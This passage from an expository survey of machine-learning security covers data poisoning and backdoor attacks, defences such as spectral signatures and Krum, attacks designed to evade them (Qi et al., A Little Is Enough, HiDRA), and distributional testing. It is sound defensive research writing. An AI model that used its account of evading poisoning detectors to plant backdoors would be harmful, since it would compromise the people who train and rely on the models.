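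This theorem is compatible with Gao and colleagues' proof that learning is possible under any budget that grows more slowly than m, as √m does. Both can hold because voting makes failures on most inputs extremely rare. Suppose each of 10,000 shard models has a 90% chance of classifying an input correctly. The chance that most of them are wrong on a clean sample is below e^(−3200), so the formula above gives about 56,600 replacements instead of 3,035. The attacker may need fewer, but would still have to change the votes of about 4,000 models.

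### Why many dimensions help the attacker

Concentration of the clean distribution can also make targeted attacks easier. Gao and colleagues study inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, where a linear rule through the centre divides the inputs into two classes. When d is large, nearly all of the sphere lies close to the boundary between the classes. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, half the points are within about 0.007 of the boundary.

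The attacker tilts the boundary towards the target by flipping the labels in a thin wedge. If the target lies at an angle θ from the boundary, the attacker has to flip a fraction 2θ/π of the labels. In 10,000 dimensions, an attacker who can flip 0.4% of the labels can target about half of all inputs. Targeting the same share in three dimensions would require flipping a third of the labels.

Their theorems both give the poisoning budget as c/√d, where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant that differs widely between the two. A learner can certify 99% of inputs if c is 1/502, which allows poisoning of 0.02% of the data in 100 dimensions and 0.002% in 10,000. If c is 20, then on at least 99% of inputs an attacker can defeat any accurate learner that returns a linear rule.

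### Predictions guaranteed to be correct

A certified prediction can be stable but wrong, as when a filter marks every message as legitimate whatever its training data. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) define a stronger guarantee in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. For each input, their learner returns a prediction and a robustness level η. The prediction is correct as long as the true rule belongs to a known class and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data. The learner can also decline to give a guarantee.

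The true rule makes no mistakes on clean examples, so it can be wrong on at most a fraction η of the corrupted data. The learner considers every rule in the class that is wrong on no more than that fraction, and gives a guarantee only where all of these rules agree. Since the true rule is one of them, their shared answer must be correct. Balcan and colleagues check whether the rules agree by adding copies of the test input with each possible label and searching for the rule that best fits the result.

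Suppose 1,000 messages have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those scoring above 50 are spam. The learner is given that the true rule is a threshold, but not where it lies. With η = 2%, the attacker can corrupt at most 20 messages. If the attacker changes nothing, thresholds from 48 to 52 are all possible, and the learner can guarantee its predictions outside that range. If the attacker relabels the spam between 50 and 52 as legitimate, the data perfectly fit a threshold of 52, and the possible range becomes 50 to 54. The learner still makes no wrong guarantees, but it can no longer guarantee predictions for scores between 52 and 54. Whatever the attack, the learner can guarantee predictions for scores below 46 and above 54, which cover 92% of messages.

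Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than this method. Two rules that differ on at most a fraction 2η of the sample can be impossible to tell apart, because the attacker can flip half the labels on which they disagree. If the two rules give different answers for some input, no learner can guarantee either answer.

The guaranteed region is therefore large when rules that agree on most of the data also agree on nearly every input. In the threshold example, the learner can guarantee its predictions for all but a fraction 4η of inputs. For linear rules through the centre of normally distributed data in d dimensions, the fraction without a guarantee is about 5η√d when η is small. With η = 0.1%, the learner can guarantee its predictions for about 95% of inputs in 100 dimensions, 53% in 10,000 dimensions and almost none in a million dimensions.

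For linear rules, Balcan and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that works under malicious noise. It requires the inputs to follow a log-concave distribution, meaning one whose density has a concave logarithm, such as a normal distribution or a uniform distribution over a convex region. The algorithm finds a rule with low error, then uses the shape of the distribution to estimate where other good rules would agree with it. The guaranteed region is close to the largest possible.

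If no rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the guarantee is weaker. The learner may be wrong, but only on inputs that every low-error rule in the class would also get wrong. Balcan and colleagues also cover learners that choose which examples to have labelled. Choosing examples this way reduces labelling costs but lets the attacker use its whole budget on the requested labels.

The guarantee also applies to inputs with a trigger, as long as the true rule labels them correctly. But it isn't much use for a large neural network. If the network could fit the training data equally well while giving a new input either label, the learner has to decline to label it. Defences for deep networks therefore usually rely on assumptions about what backdoor examples look like.

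### Poison that stands out inside the network

A neural network turns an image into a vector of numbers, the image's latent representation, and the last layer uses this vector to predict a label. Researchers noticed that networks trained on backdoored data often represent poisoned and clean examples very differently, even when both have the same label. Defences based on latent separability assume that the two groups form separate clusters.

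Spectral signatures, which Tran and co-authors introduced in 2018, is one of these defences:

1. Train a network on the data as received.
2. For each class, collect the latent representations of all the training examples with that label.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Remove the examples farthest out along that direction, and train again.

This is close to one round of the filter for robust means, applied to the network's representations. It works if the poison is far enough from the clean data to dominate the variance. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones, and the clean representations have variance 1 in every direction. If the centres of the two groups are 10 apart, the poison adds about 2.8 to the variance along the line between the centres. If they are 2 apart, it adds only 0.11, and natural variation in some other direction could easily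 be larger.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the separation. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it overwhelms the rest of the image. Or it may learn a separate shortcut for the poisoned images, since the rule "if the trigger is present, answer cat" has nothing to do with recognising cats.

They then designed attacks to weaken both effects. Some training images with a trigger kept their correct labels, so the network had to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger. The triggers in the training images were also more varied, and weaker than the one used at test time. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each defence detected on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. SPECTRE resembles spectral signatures but uses robust estimates of the mean and covariance. The other two defences look for more than one group within a class.

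| Defence | Six earlier attacks | New attack, blended trigger | New attack, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the network was retrained, the earlier attacks worked on at most 7.7% of images with the trigger, while the new attacks still worked on 69.0% and 94.8%. Activation clustering and SCAn each completely missed at least one of the earlier attacks, so their version of the assumption was already unreliable.

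Qi and colleagues also measured the separation directly with a silhouette score, which is higher when groups are more distinct. It was at least 0.26 for the earlier attacks and about 0.1 for the new ones. They could still see some difference when they used the true labels of clean and poisoned images to find the best dividing line, and a better detector might be able to use it. The new attacks also became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Latent separability may therefore be a more reasonable assumption when the attacker has to use a lot of poison.

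A defender can't easily check this assumption because it concerns representations that the network learned partly from poisoned data. Sphere and slab filters have a similar problem when they estimate class centres from poisoned data.

### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that every backdoor defence must rely on some assumption about the data or the attack. As an illustration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A network trained on the result was more likely to classify a photograph of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it, even though every altered training image was still a correctly labelled cat.

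Some backdoors exist without any poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make a network trained on the original ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made a network more likely to classify them as "deer".

They support the argument with examples, but the argument follows the same logic as the proof with two clean distributions. The same collection of cats in hats could come from an attacker or from owners who like to dress up their cats. A defender who knows how often cats wear hats could do better, but that knowledge is an assumption about the clean distribution.

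Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind several other defences. Some assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which isn't true of the hats. A defence by Jin and co-authors assumes that training on backdoor examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attack that uses correctly labelled images can violate this, because the network also learns correct information from those images.

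Voting over shards doesn't require the defender to identify the poison. But Khaddaj and colleagues point out that it works well only if a network can classify accurately using features that appear in more examples than the attacker can change. They consider this unrealistic for many real datasets, where some important features are rare.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature. They define a feature as anything that is either present or absent in an input, such as a hat. To measure its strength, they look at how the model's output on examples with the feature changes as more such examples enter the training set. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature when exactly k others like them are in the training set. A higher output means that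 the model is more confident in the example's training label. The strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, because each new photograph of it helps the model recognise the others. Grass is a weak one, because one more photograph with grass in it changes very little.

Suppose the attacker plants the trigger in p examples, and the defender trains many models, each on a random fraction α of the data. A typical model's training set then contains αp examples with the trigger. The assumption is that, at k = αp, the trigger is stronger by at least some δ > 0 than every other feature found in exactly p examples.

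A successful attack provides some support for this. Without poison, the model should rarely give the attacker's label to images with the trigger, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g(p) is high, so the output must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. Khaddaj and colleagues add that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's trigger. A company under attack might disagree, since it may care more about a planted backdoor that someone intends to use than about a stronger natural one.

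The defender doesn't know what the trigger is, so the method has to compare all possible features at once. It uses datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a model's output on a given example based on which training examples were used. Each training example gets a weight that estimates how much including it raises or lowers the output. For any group of training examples, the defender can then calculate how much more the members raise the output on one another than examples outside the group do. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this difference approximates the strength of the feature the group shares.

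If the datamodels are accurate enough, the group of p examples with the highest score is exactly the set of backdoored examples. The precise condition is

δ > 2pC√e × n^(1/4),

where n is the number of training examples, e is the datamodels' mean squared error and C is a constant. This is demanding. With 750 backdoored images among 50,000, δ must exceed about 22,000 × C√e, although δ is only the difference that a single extra example makes.

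The theorem also requires the defender to know p and to find the best group exactly, which is NP-hard in general. Khaddaj and colleagues instead run an approximate search for several group sizes, starting from 1,000 random groups for each size. They score each example by how often it appears in the resulting groups, remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain.

Tests of the defence on CIFAR-10 used eight backdoor attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the training set. The defence removed 10% of the data, or 20% in one case. Without it, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%. With it, accuracy on these images was 83.1% to 85.1%, about the same as on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because most of the removed images were clean in many of the tests.

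Jin and co-authors' defence did slightly better on images with the trigger in six of the eight tests, but it reached only 71.3% in one of the others. SPECTRE did badly in several tests, leaving accuracy on images with the trigger at 20.2% in one with 1.5% mislabelled images. Yet it had detected nearly all the poison in Qi and colleagues' tests of earlier attacks. The two studies used different networks and amounts of poison, which may explain the discrepancy. So even against ordinary attacks, success in one setting is weak evidence that latent separability will hold in another.

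### When the strongest-feature assumption fails

The assumption failed in one of the eight tests. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images and trained each model on a random half of the data, which included about 1,250 backdoored images. These were enough for the model to learn the trigger fully. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked very well.

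Khaddaj and colleagues measured how well the strength scores separated backdoored images from clean ones by the chance that a random backdoored image scored higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 60.9% in the failed test and at least 97.0% in the other seven. When they trained each model on 30% of the data instead of half, the failed test's result rose to 99.3%. But they found the cause of the failure by examining how the models responded to the backdoored images, and a real defender wouldn't know which images those were. A defender could try several subset sizes, but the method already takes a lot of computation, since each test used 100,000 trained models.

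An attacker might also settle for a weaker backdoor. The eight tests used two types of attack that predate the defence, so they don't show how it would perform against someone trying to violate its assumption. Qi and colleagues deliberately weakened the link between a blended trigger and the label, and their attack still worked on 76.5% of images when there was no defence.

Natural features can cause the opposite error. If a rare dog breed is the strongest feature in a clean dataset, the method will tend to remove photographs of that breed, much as the robust mean filter removed the insurer's clinics. A person could review the flagged images before deleting them. They would probably recognise a red square in the corner of many photographs as a planted trigger, but might not suspect a cat in a hat.

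## Distributed training: assuming that honest participants agree

Several hospitals can train one model together without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital acts as a worker. In every round, a central server sends the workers the current model. Each worker uses some of its own data to compute a gradient, which serves as a proposed change to the model, and the server averages the gradients and updates the model. Companies train models the same way across the machines in a data centre or across customers' phones. When each worker's data are private, engineers call this arrangement federated learning.

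A malicious worker can send the server any vector, so it doesn't need to poison any examples. Most guarantees hold even if it sees the honest workers' vectors first and cooperates with other malicious workers. Computer scientists call such workers Byzantine. If the server simply averages the vectors, a single Byzantine worker can move the model anywhere.

The server never sees the data, so it can judge a worker's vector only by comparing it with the others. Robust aggregation rules make this comparison in different ways, and their guarantees depend on how closely the honest workers' vectors agree.

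### How Krum chooses a gradient

Blanchard and co-authors introduced a rule called Krum in 2017. It uses one worker's vector in each round and ignores the rest. If there are n workers and the server expects up to m of them to be malicious, Krum works as follows:

1. For each vector, compute the squared distance to every other vector.
2. Add up the n − m − 2 smallest of these squared distances. The sum is the vector's score.
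3. Update the model with the vector that has the lowest score.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, so each gradient is one number, and two of seven workers are malicious. The honest workers send 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.5, and the malicious ones both send −10. The average is −0.63, which would move the model in the wrong direction. Krum scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then selects the gradient with the lowest score. Here it selects 3.0, which scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. The malicious gradients are at distance zero from each other, but their other two nearest neighbours are honest gradients about 13 away, so they each score about 333.

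With three malicious workers out of seven, Krum would add up only two squared distances per vector, so three identical malicious vectors would each score zero. The attackers therefore have to be slightly fewer than half.

Krum's guarantee also requires the honest gradients to be independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient (the gradient of the expected loss). They must vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. Krum's output then points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, so a small enough step should reduce the loss.

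### When honest gradients vary too much

The condition on variation limits the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, divided by the length of the true gradient. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, call this the variance-to-norm ratio, although the distance is a standard deviation. They put the limit at 0.08 for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several vectors instead of choosing one, when 5 of 18 workers are malicious.

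Suppose the gradient of a single example is typically 8 away from the true gradient. Averaging a batch of 256 examples reduces this distance by a factor of √256 = 16, to 0.5. Early in training, the true gradient might have length 10, so the ratio of distance to length is 0.05 and the condition holds. Later, when the model fits better, the true gradient might have length 2, so the ratio is 0.25 and the condition fails. Each worker would need batches of 2,500 examples to reduce the ratio to 0.08. As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, so with any fixed batch size and some remaining noise, the condition eventually fails.

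Suppose the honest workers in the seven-worker example instead send −1.0, −0.4, 0.5, 1.4 and 2.0, which average 0.5. If both malicious workers send −0.6, each of their vectors has a score of 0.20, lower than any honest vector's. Krum therefore chooses −0.6, and the model moves in the wrong direction. The value −0.6 doesn't look suspicious, because two honest workers also sent negative numbers.

El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the ratio over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier and compared it with the limits for two rules, Multi-Krum and minimum-diameter averaging. Minimum-diameter averaging takes the average of the group of n − m vectors whose two most distant members are closest together. The limit for this second rule is (n − m)/2m, which for 18 workers is 8.5 with one malicious worker and 1.3 with five.

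Multi-Krum failed to meet its condition at every batch size tested, up to 256. Minimum-diameter averaging met its condition at a batch size of 128 with one malicious worker, but with five it failed even at 256. These results come from one small setup and cover only the start of training. The true gradient is probably longer then than it will be later, so the condition may become harder to meet as training continues. A failed condition means only that the theorem no longer applies, and an attacker would still have to find a way to exploit the failure.

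### Small shifts within the honest spread

Earlier defences relied on harmful vectors lying far from the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do harm with vectors that stay close to the honest ones. The malicious workers all make the same small change to many parameters at once, and keep it within the range over which honest workers already differ.

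They trained image classifiers with 51 workers and tried Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan as defences. The trimmed mean handles each parameter separately and averages only the values near the median. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to choose a set of vectors, then takes their trimmed mean. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the model was 59.6% accurate without an attack. The table shows the results when 20% of the workers were malicious. One reported fall is larger than the original accuracy, so the falls must be relative. The last column is calculated on that basis.

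| Rule | Reported fall in accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |

All three defences did worse than the plain average, which diluted the malicious vectors with the honest ones. Krum did worst because it uses a single vector, which could be malicious. Even with 5% of workers malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%. A server can't return to averaging, though, because a cruder attack with one huge vector would then succeed.

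The attack did less damage on handwritten digits. Baruch and colleagues explain that this task is easier, so honest workers soon agree on the direction of the gradient, which limits how far the attacker can shift it. They also planted backdoors with 24% of the workers malicious. Under the three defences, the CIFAR-10 model assigned the attacker's label to 81–95% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 52% and 56%.

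The assumption that honest gradients come from the same distribution also helps the attacker, because malicious workers can then use their own data to learn how much honest gradients vary. Keeping the other workers' data secret therefore offers little protection.

El Mhamdi and colleagues ran the same attack against minimum-diameter averaging with 20 workers. The attack had a clear effect once more than about 20% of the workers were malicious. With eight malicious workers, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. They attribute this drop to the condition on variation not holding.

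### Adding up gradients over time

A small shift is hard to see in one round but easier to see over many. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence based on this, SafeguardSGD. The server keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients and permanently excludes any worker whose sum ends up too far from those of the majority.

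Suppose the random error in an honest gradient is typically about 1 per round, and a malicious worker adds a constant shift of 0.5 each round. In any one round, the shift is well within the noise. Over 100 rounds, the honest errors partly cancel and add up to about 10, while the shift adds up to 50.

The theorem covers any share of malicious workers below one half. It still assumes that each honest worker's gradient equals the true gradient on average and stays within a fixed distance of it, but this distance no longer has to be small compared with the true gradient. Training takes longer as the malicious share α grows. With n workers, the number of rounds needed to reduce the true gradient to a given small size is proportional to α² + 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 workers, a malicious share of 10% doubles the number of rounds compared with having none, and a share of 30% multiplies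 it by ten. Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that the method withstood Baruch and colleagues' attack in experiments as well as in theory, and generally beat earlier defences when training deep networks.

### Participants with different data

In a data centre, the owner can shuffle the data before dividing them among the machines, so honest gradients come from the same distribution. Hospitals can't pool and shuffle their data this way. If one hospital treats only children, its gradients will differ from the others' in every round, and Krum will rarely select them. SafeguardSGD is even less suitable, because a consistent difference between honest hospitals adds up over time just as a malicious shift does, and the server may permanently exclude the children's hospital.

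Larger batches reduce the noise in each hospital's gradient, but the gradients still converge to different values. A malicious hospital can therefore imitate an honest one with unusual patients, and the server cannot tell the two apart.

More recent guarantees accept that honest workers differ and make the error depend on how much. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use a definition of this kind. A rule is robust with coefficient κ if, whatever the malicious workers send,

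(distance between the rule's output and the honest average)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest vectors in the direction where they vary most).

The target is now the average of the honest workers' gradients, so the children's hospital counts as much as any other. But no rule can have a κ below m/(n − 2m). For 20 workers with two malicious, that is 0.125, so the best possible error bound is about 0.35 times the honest workers' standard deviation. With eight malicious workers, κ is at least 2, and the factor rises to 1.4. If the honest workers disagree strongly, an error of this size may be larger than the gradient, and the model can stop improving well short of the best solution.

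Suppose there are nine hospitals, three of them malicious. Three honest hospitals send +1 and the other three send −1, so the honest average is 0. The server uses smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which averages the n − m vectors (here six) whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. If the malicious hospitals all send 2, the server keeps their three vectors and the three at +1, because the variance of those six is 0.25, compared with 1 for the six honest vectors. The server then moves the model by 1.5 instead of 0 and discards the three honest hospitals that sent −1.

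### Models with millions of parameters

For a large network, each worker's vector has millions of entries. The trimmed mean's error can grow with the square root of the number of entries, d, while the filter for robust means keeps the error to order √ε when a share ε of the workers is malicious.

Choudhary and colleagues reached this bound for small d with an attack called HiDRA. It keeps the malicious vectors just inside the variance that the filter tolerates, so the filter removes none of them.

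The filter is too slow for larger models, because the time needed to find the direction of largest variance exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic growth, it would take about 47 days for a small image network with 300,000 parameters, and the filter may need to repeat it several times per round.

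Practical versions therefore cut each vector into chunks, often of 1,000 entries, and filter each chunk separately. An attacker can then cause the maximum error in every chunk. With 300 chunks, the total error is about 17 times (√300) the error in one chunk. In several of Choudhary and colleagues' tests with 20% of the vectors corrupted, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5% in the same tests.

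Two of the three researchers behind HiDRA then helped to design a faster filter. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents this filter, RandEigen, which doesn't need to split vectors into chunks and has a running time roughly proportional to their total size. RandEigen shortens each vector by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves the distances between vectors. By the paper's formula, a vector with 262,144 entries shrinks to about 1,250. The server can quickly find the direction of largest variance among these short vectors, and uses it to decide which of the original vectors to remove.

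RandEigen also doesn't require the honest variance in advance. It stops filtering when the largest variance hardly changes from one round to the next, so an attacker has no fixed threshold to stay just below.

Lee and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 100 workers, 20% of them malicious. Under the HiDRA attack, RandEigen kept accuracy at 93.4% on handwritten digits and 76.8% on pictures of clothing, compared with 94.5% and 81.1% without an attack. With the chunked filter, accuracy fell to about 10% on both. RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per training step, and the chunked filter took 32 to 42. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters, to classify reviews as positive or negative, and RandEigen protected it too.

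The theorem is much weaker than these results. It assumes that at most one worker in 12 is malicious, and it bounds the expected error by √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the honest workers' standard deviation in the worst direction. The bound doesn't depend on d, but it is about 188 standard deviations at ε = 5% and 903 at 1%. An attacker with fewer workers shouldn't be able to do more harm, so the bound is probably loose for small ε.

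The theorem also requires the honest vectors to be stable, meaning that no small group of them has much effect on the overall mean or variance. Any finite set of vectors meets this requirement with the constants that Lee and colleagues chose, because they measure error from the honest workers' average, in units of the honest workers' spread. The theorem holds even when the honest workers disagree, but its guarantee weakens as their disagreement grows.

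HiDRA was a favorable test for RandEigen, because HiDRA exploits chunks and fixed thresholds, and RandEigen has neither. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might do harm while hardly biasing any single update. Baruch and colleagues' attack looks like a natural candidate, but Lee and colleagues don't include it in their list of attacks on distributed training.

### Controlling messages or only data

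The malicious workers considered so far could send anything. A weaker attacker can change a worker's training data but not its software, so the worker still computes the gradient correctly, but on corrupted data. A hospital whose records someone has altered would be such a worker.

Earlier research found that the two attackers can do about equal damage to the loss on the honest workers' training data. Boudou and colleagues studied generalisation, the difference between the loss on training data and on fresh data. They measured how much replacing one honest training example can change the trained model. If a single example can change the model a lot, performance on the training data is a poor guide to performance on fresh data.

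Malicious workers provably make the model more sensitive whether they control the data or the messages, but by different amounts. For convex losses and a server that uses SMEA, controlling the data adds an amount of order m/(n − m). Controlling the messages adds an amount of order √(m/(n − 2m)) when at least a third of the workers are malicious. For 15 workers, ignoring constants, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1.0 with five malicious workers, and 0.9 and 2.6 with seven.

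The gap arises because a worker that controls its messages can react during training. Suppose changing one example at an honest hospital slightly alters that hospital's gradient. Malicious workers who see the gradients can respond by sending something completely different, so a tiny change in the data changes the course of training. Someone who controls only a worker's data has to choose it before training starts. The gradients computed from that data also stay within the limits set by the loss function, and they change only gradually as the model changes.

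The proof uses an artificial problem with one parameter, in which two groups of honest workers pull the parameter in opposite directions. It shows that the gap can occur, but not that it is this large in ordinary training. When Boudou and colleagues simulated the problem with 15 workers, message control did more harm than data poisoning for every number of malicious workers from one to seven. When fewer than a third of workers are malicious, it is not known whether the gap is more than a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues add that earlier proofs of similar error rates for the two attackers assumed that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution.

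A defender can try to turn the stronger attacker into the weaker one. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a worker prove it computed its gradient correctly from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. The server would still need a robust rule, because the committed data may be poisoned.

All these guarantees assume the server is honest. El Mhamdi and colleagues drop this assumption by running the server on several machines and letting workers check the models they receive. Their method requires that fewer than a third of the servers be malicious. In their tests, it reduced accuracy by about 5% and made training about 24% slower.

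### How many participants are malicious

Experiments in this field commonly assume that at least 20% of the workers are malicious. Shejwalkar and co-authors objected in 2022 that production systems would face smaller shares. Their criticism implies that researchers assume too strong an attacker, the opposite of what Baruch and colleagues' criticism implies.

The objection is most convincing for fleets of phones. To control 20% of a million phones, an attacker would have to compromise 200,000 of them. If the attacker compromised 1,000, or 0.1%, and the server picked 100 phones at random for each round, about 90% of rounds would include no malicious phone, and about one round in 15 million would include five or more. When so few phones are malicious, a rule like Krum may lose more accuracy by ignoring honest phones than it preserves by stopping attackers. The server would still need some protection,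 such as a cap on the length of each vector.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can't register fake phones. If it can cheaply register thousands, its share may be far higher than an estimate based on compromised devices alone. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by explicitly assuming that the system can authenticate the source of every message.

In a small group, such as a consortium of ten hospitals, one compromised member is already 10% of the workers, and two are 20%. Hospitals' data are also more likely to differ systematically than data from phones in a large fleet, and the server has few honest vectors to compare. So the high shares of compromised workers in the experiments are most realistic in small groups, where it is also hardest to defend the assumption that honest participants agree.

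## Checking the assumptions on the data in hand

An insurer that assumes its claims have bounded variance, or a group of hospitals that assumes its honest members agree, would like to check that assumption before relying on it. The obvious check, testing whether the training data follow the assumed distribution, usually takes far too much data.

Suppose each patient record has 100 yes-or-no features, and the defender assumes that all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations are equally likely. Until some combination repeats, the sample looks much the same whether patients can have any combination or only a random half of them. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, put the number of records needed to tell the difference at around 2⁵⁰, or a million billion. If the defender instead assumes a normal distribution, no finite sample is enough to check it. The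 data could come from a distribution on an enormous but finite set of points, themselves drawn beforehand from the normal distribution. The total variation distance between this distribution and the normal is 1, the largest possible, yet samples from the two look alike.

The defender could instead train a classifier and measure its error on fresh examples. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, explain why this fails when labels are noisy. An error of 25%, for example, could mean either that the labels are so noisy that no rule of the chosen kind could get below 24%, or that an almost perfect rule exists and the learner missed it because the data violated its assumption.

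### Testing only what the learner needs

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed a more modest test, in a framework now called testable learning. The learner looks for a rule from some class, such as linear classifiers. Let opt be the lowest error of any rule in that class on the distribution that supplied the data, and let γ be a small excess error that the defender will accept. A tester and a learner form a valid pair if they meet two conditions:

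- If the tester has a reasonable chance of accepting data from some distribution, the learner's error on that distribution is at most opt + γ, with high probability.
- If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with high probability.

The tester may accept data that violate the assumption, as long as the violation doesn't harm the learner.

With poisoned data, opt refers to the data as received. Suppose some rule in the class labels every clean example correctly, and an oblivious attacker can change a fraction ε of the distribution. That rule has an error of at most ε on the poisoned distribution, so if the tester accepts, the learner's error there is at most ε + γ. The clean distribution is within ε of the poisoned one, so the learner's error on clean data is at most 2ε + γ. With the test, the defender doesn't have to trust an assumption about the inputs, but still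 has to assume a limit on how much of the distribution the attacker can change.

### How moments can replace the full distribution

The kth moment of a distribution is the average of x^k. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the first six moments are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. A tester can compare these with the moments of the sample.

Suppose each message has a single score, and the defender wants an upper limit on the share of scores above 2. The polynomial ((2x + 1)/5)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever x is at least 2, so its average is at least the share of scores above 2. It expands to (4x² + 4x + 1)/25, so its average depends only on the first two moments. If these match the standard normal distribution, the average is (4 + 0 + 1)/25, or 20%, so at most 20% of scores can exceed 2, whatever else is true of the distribution. A suitable polynomial of degree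 4 lowers the limit to 10.5%. The true share for a standard normal distribution is 2.3%.

A threshold rule is a step, equal to 0 on one side of the threshold and 1 on the other. With higher degrees, one polynomial can stay just above the step and another just below it. If the average gap between these sandwiching polynomials is small for normal data, it is equally small for any data with the same moments. A low-degree polynomial then approximates the threshold rule well on the actual data, which the learner needs because it fits a polynomial to the labels.

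The data can still be far from normal. For example, a score that is 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has exactly the same first five moments as a standard normal distribution. Yet the share of scores below a threshold can differ from the normal share by 33 percentage points. A similar distribution on 20 values matches the first 39 moments, and the largest difference falls to about 14 points. The difference is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of matched moments, so reducing it to one point would require matching nearly 8,000 moments.

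With one feature, a defender could count the scores on each side of every threshold. Moments become useful with many features, because a linear classifier can weight the features in too many ways to check one at a time. The defender can compute the moments of every weighted sum from the averages of products of features. For two features, the second moment of ax + by is a² times the average of x², plus 2ab times the average of xy, plus b² times the average of y², so these three averages are enough to compute it for any a and b.

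Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester for linear classifiers with normal inputs works as follows:

1. Reject if too many examples have an extreme value in any feature.
2. Discard the few extreme examples that remain.
3. Average every product of up to k features, counting repeats, and reject if any average is too far from its normal value.
4. Otherwise, accept.

Data with nearly normal moments provably has few extreme values in any direction and doesn't bunch up in any narrow strip, and these two properties are enough for the learner. With d features, the running time is about d^(1/γ⁴), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. Later work reduced this to about d^(1/γ²), which matches the best learners that don't test anything. But for 100 features and γ = 0.1, even the faster version takes on the order of 100¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring the same factors. The results show that such a test is possible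 in principle, but nobody could run it at that accuracy.

### Where testing costs more than learning

For some classes, testing is provably much harder than learning. If the inputs are normally distributed and the correct rule is a convex region, a known learner takes about d^(√d) steps for fixed γ. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in d. In their proof, the data come from a large, finite set of points drawn from the normal distribution, and a tester cannot distinguish these data from truly normal data. In many dimensions, almost none of these points lies between the others, so a convex region can contain any subset of them and exclude the rest. Labels on the points the learner has seen then give no information about the others. They prove a similar bound for monotone rules, where switching a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from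 yes to no.

For other classes, the main obstacle is computing time. Bun and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference, over all rules in a class, in how often a rule outputs yes under each distribution. Estimating this distance to within γ takes about v/γ² examples, ignoring constants, where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce. For linear classifiers v is d + 1, where d is the number of features, so 100 features and γ = 0.05 require about 40,000 examples. But the general method compares the data with the assumed distribution for every rule in the class, which is usually far too slow. The known efficient tests cover simple classes, such as small decision trees and combinations of a few linear classifiers, under specific distributions such as the normal.

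### Testing an assumption about noise

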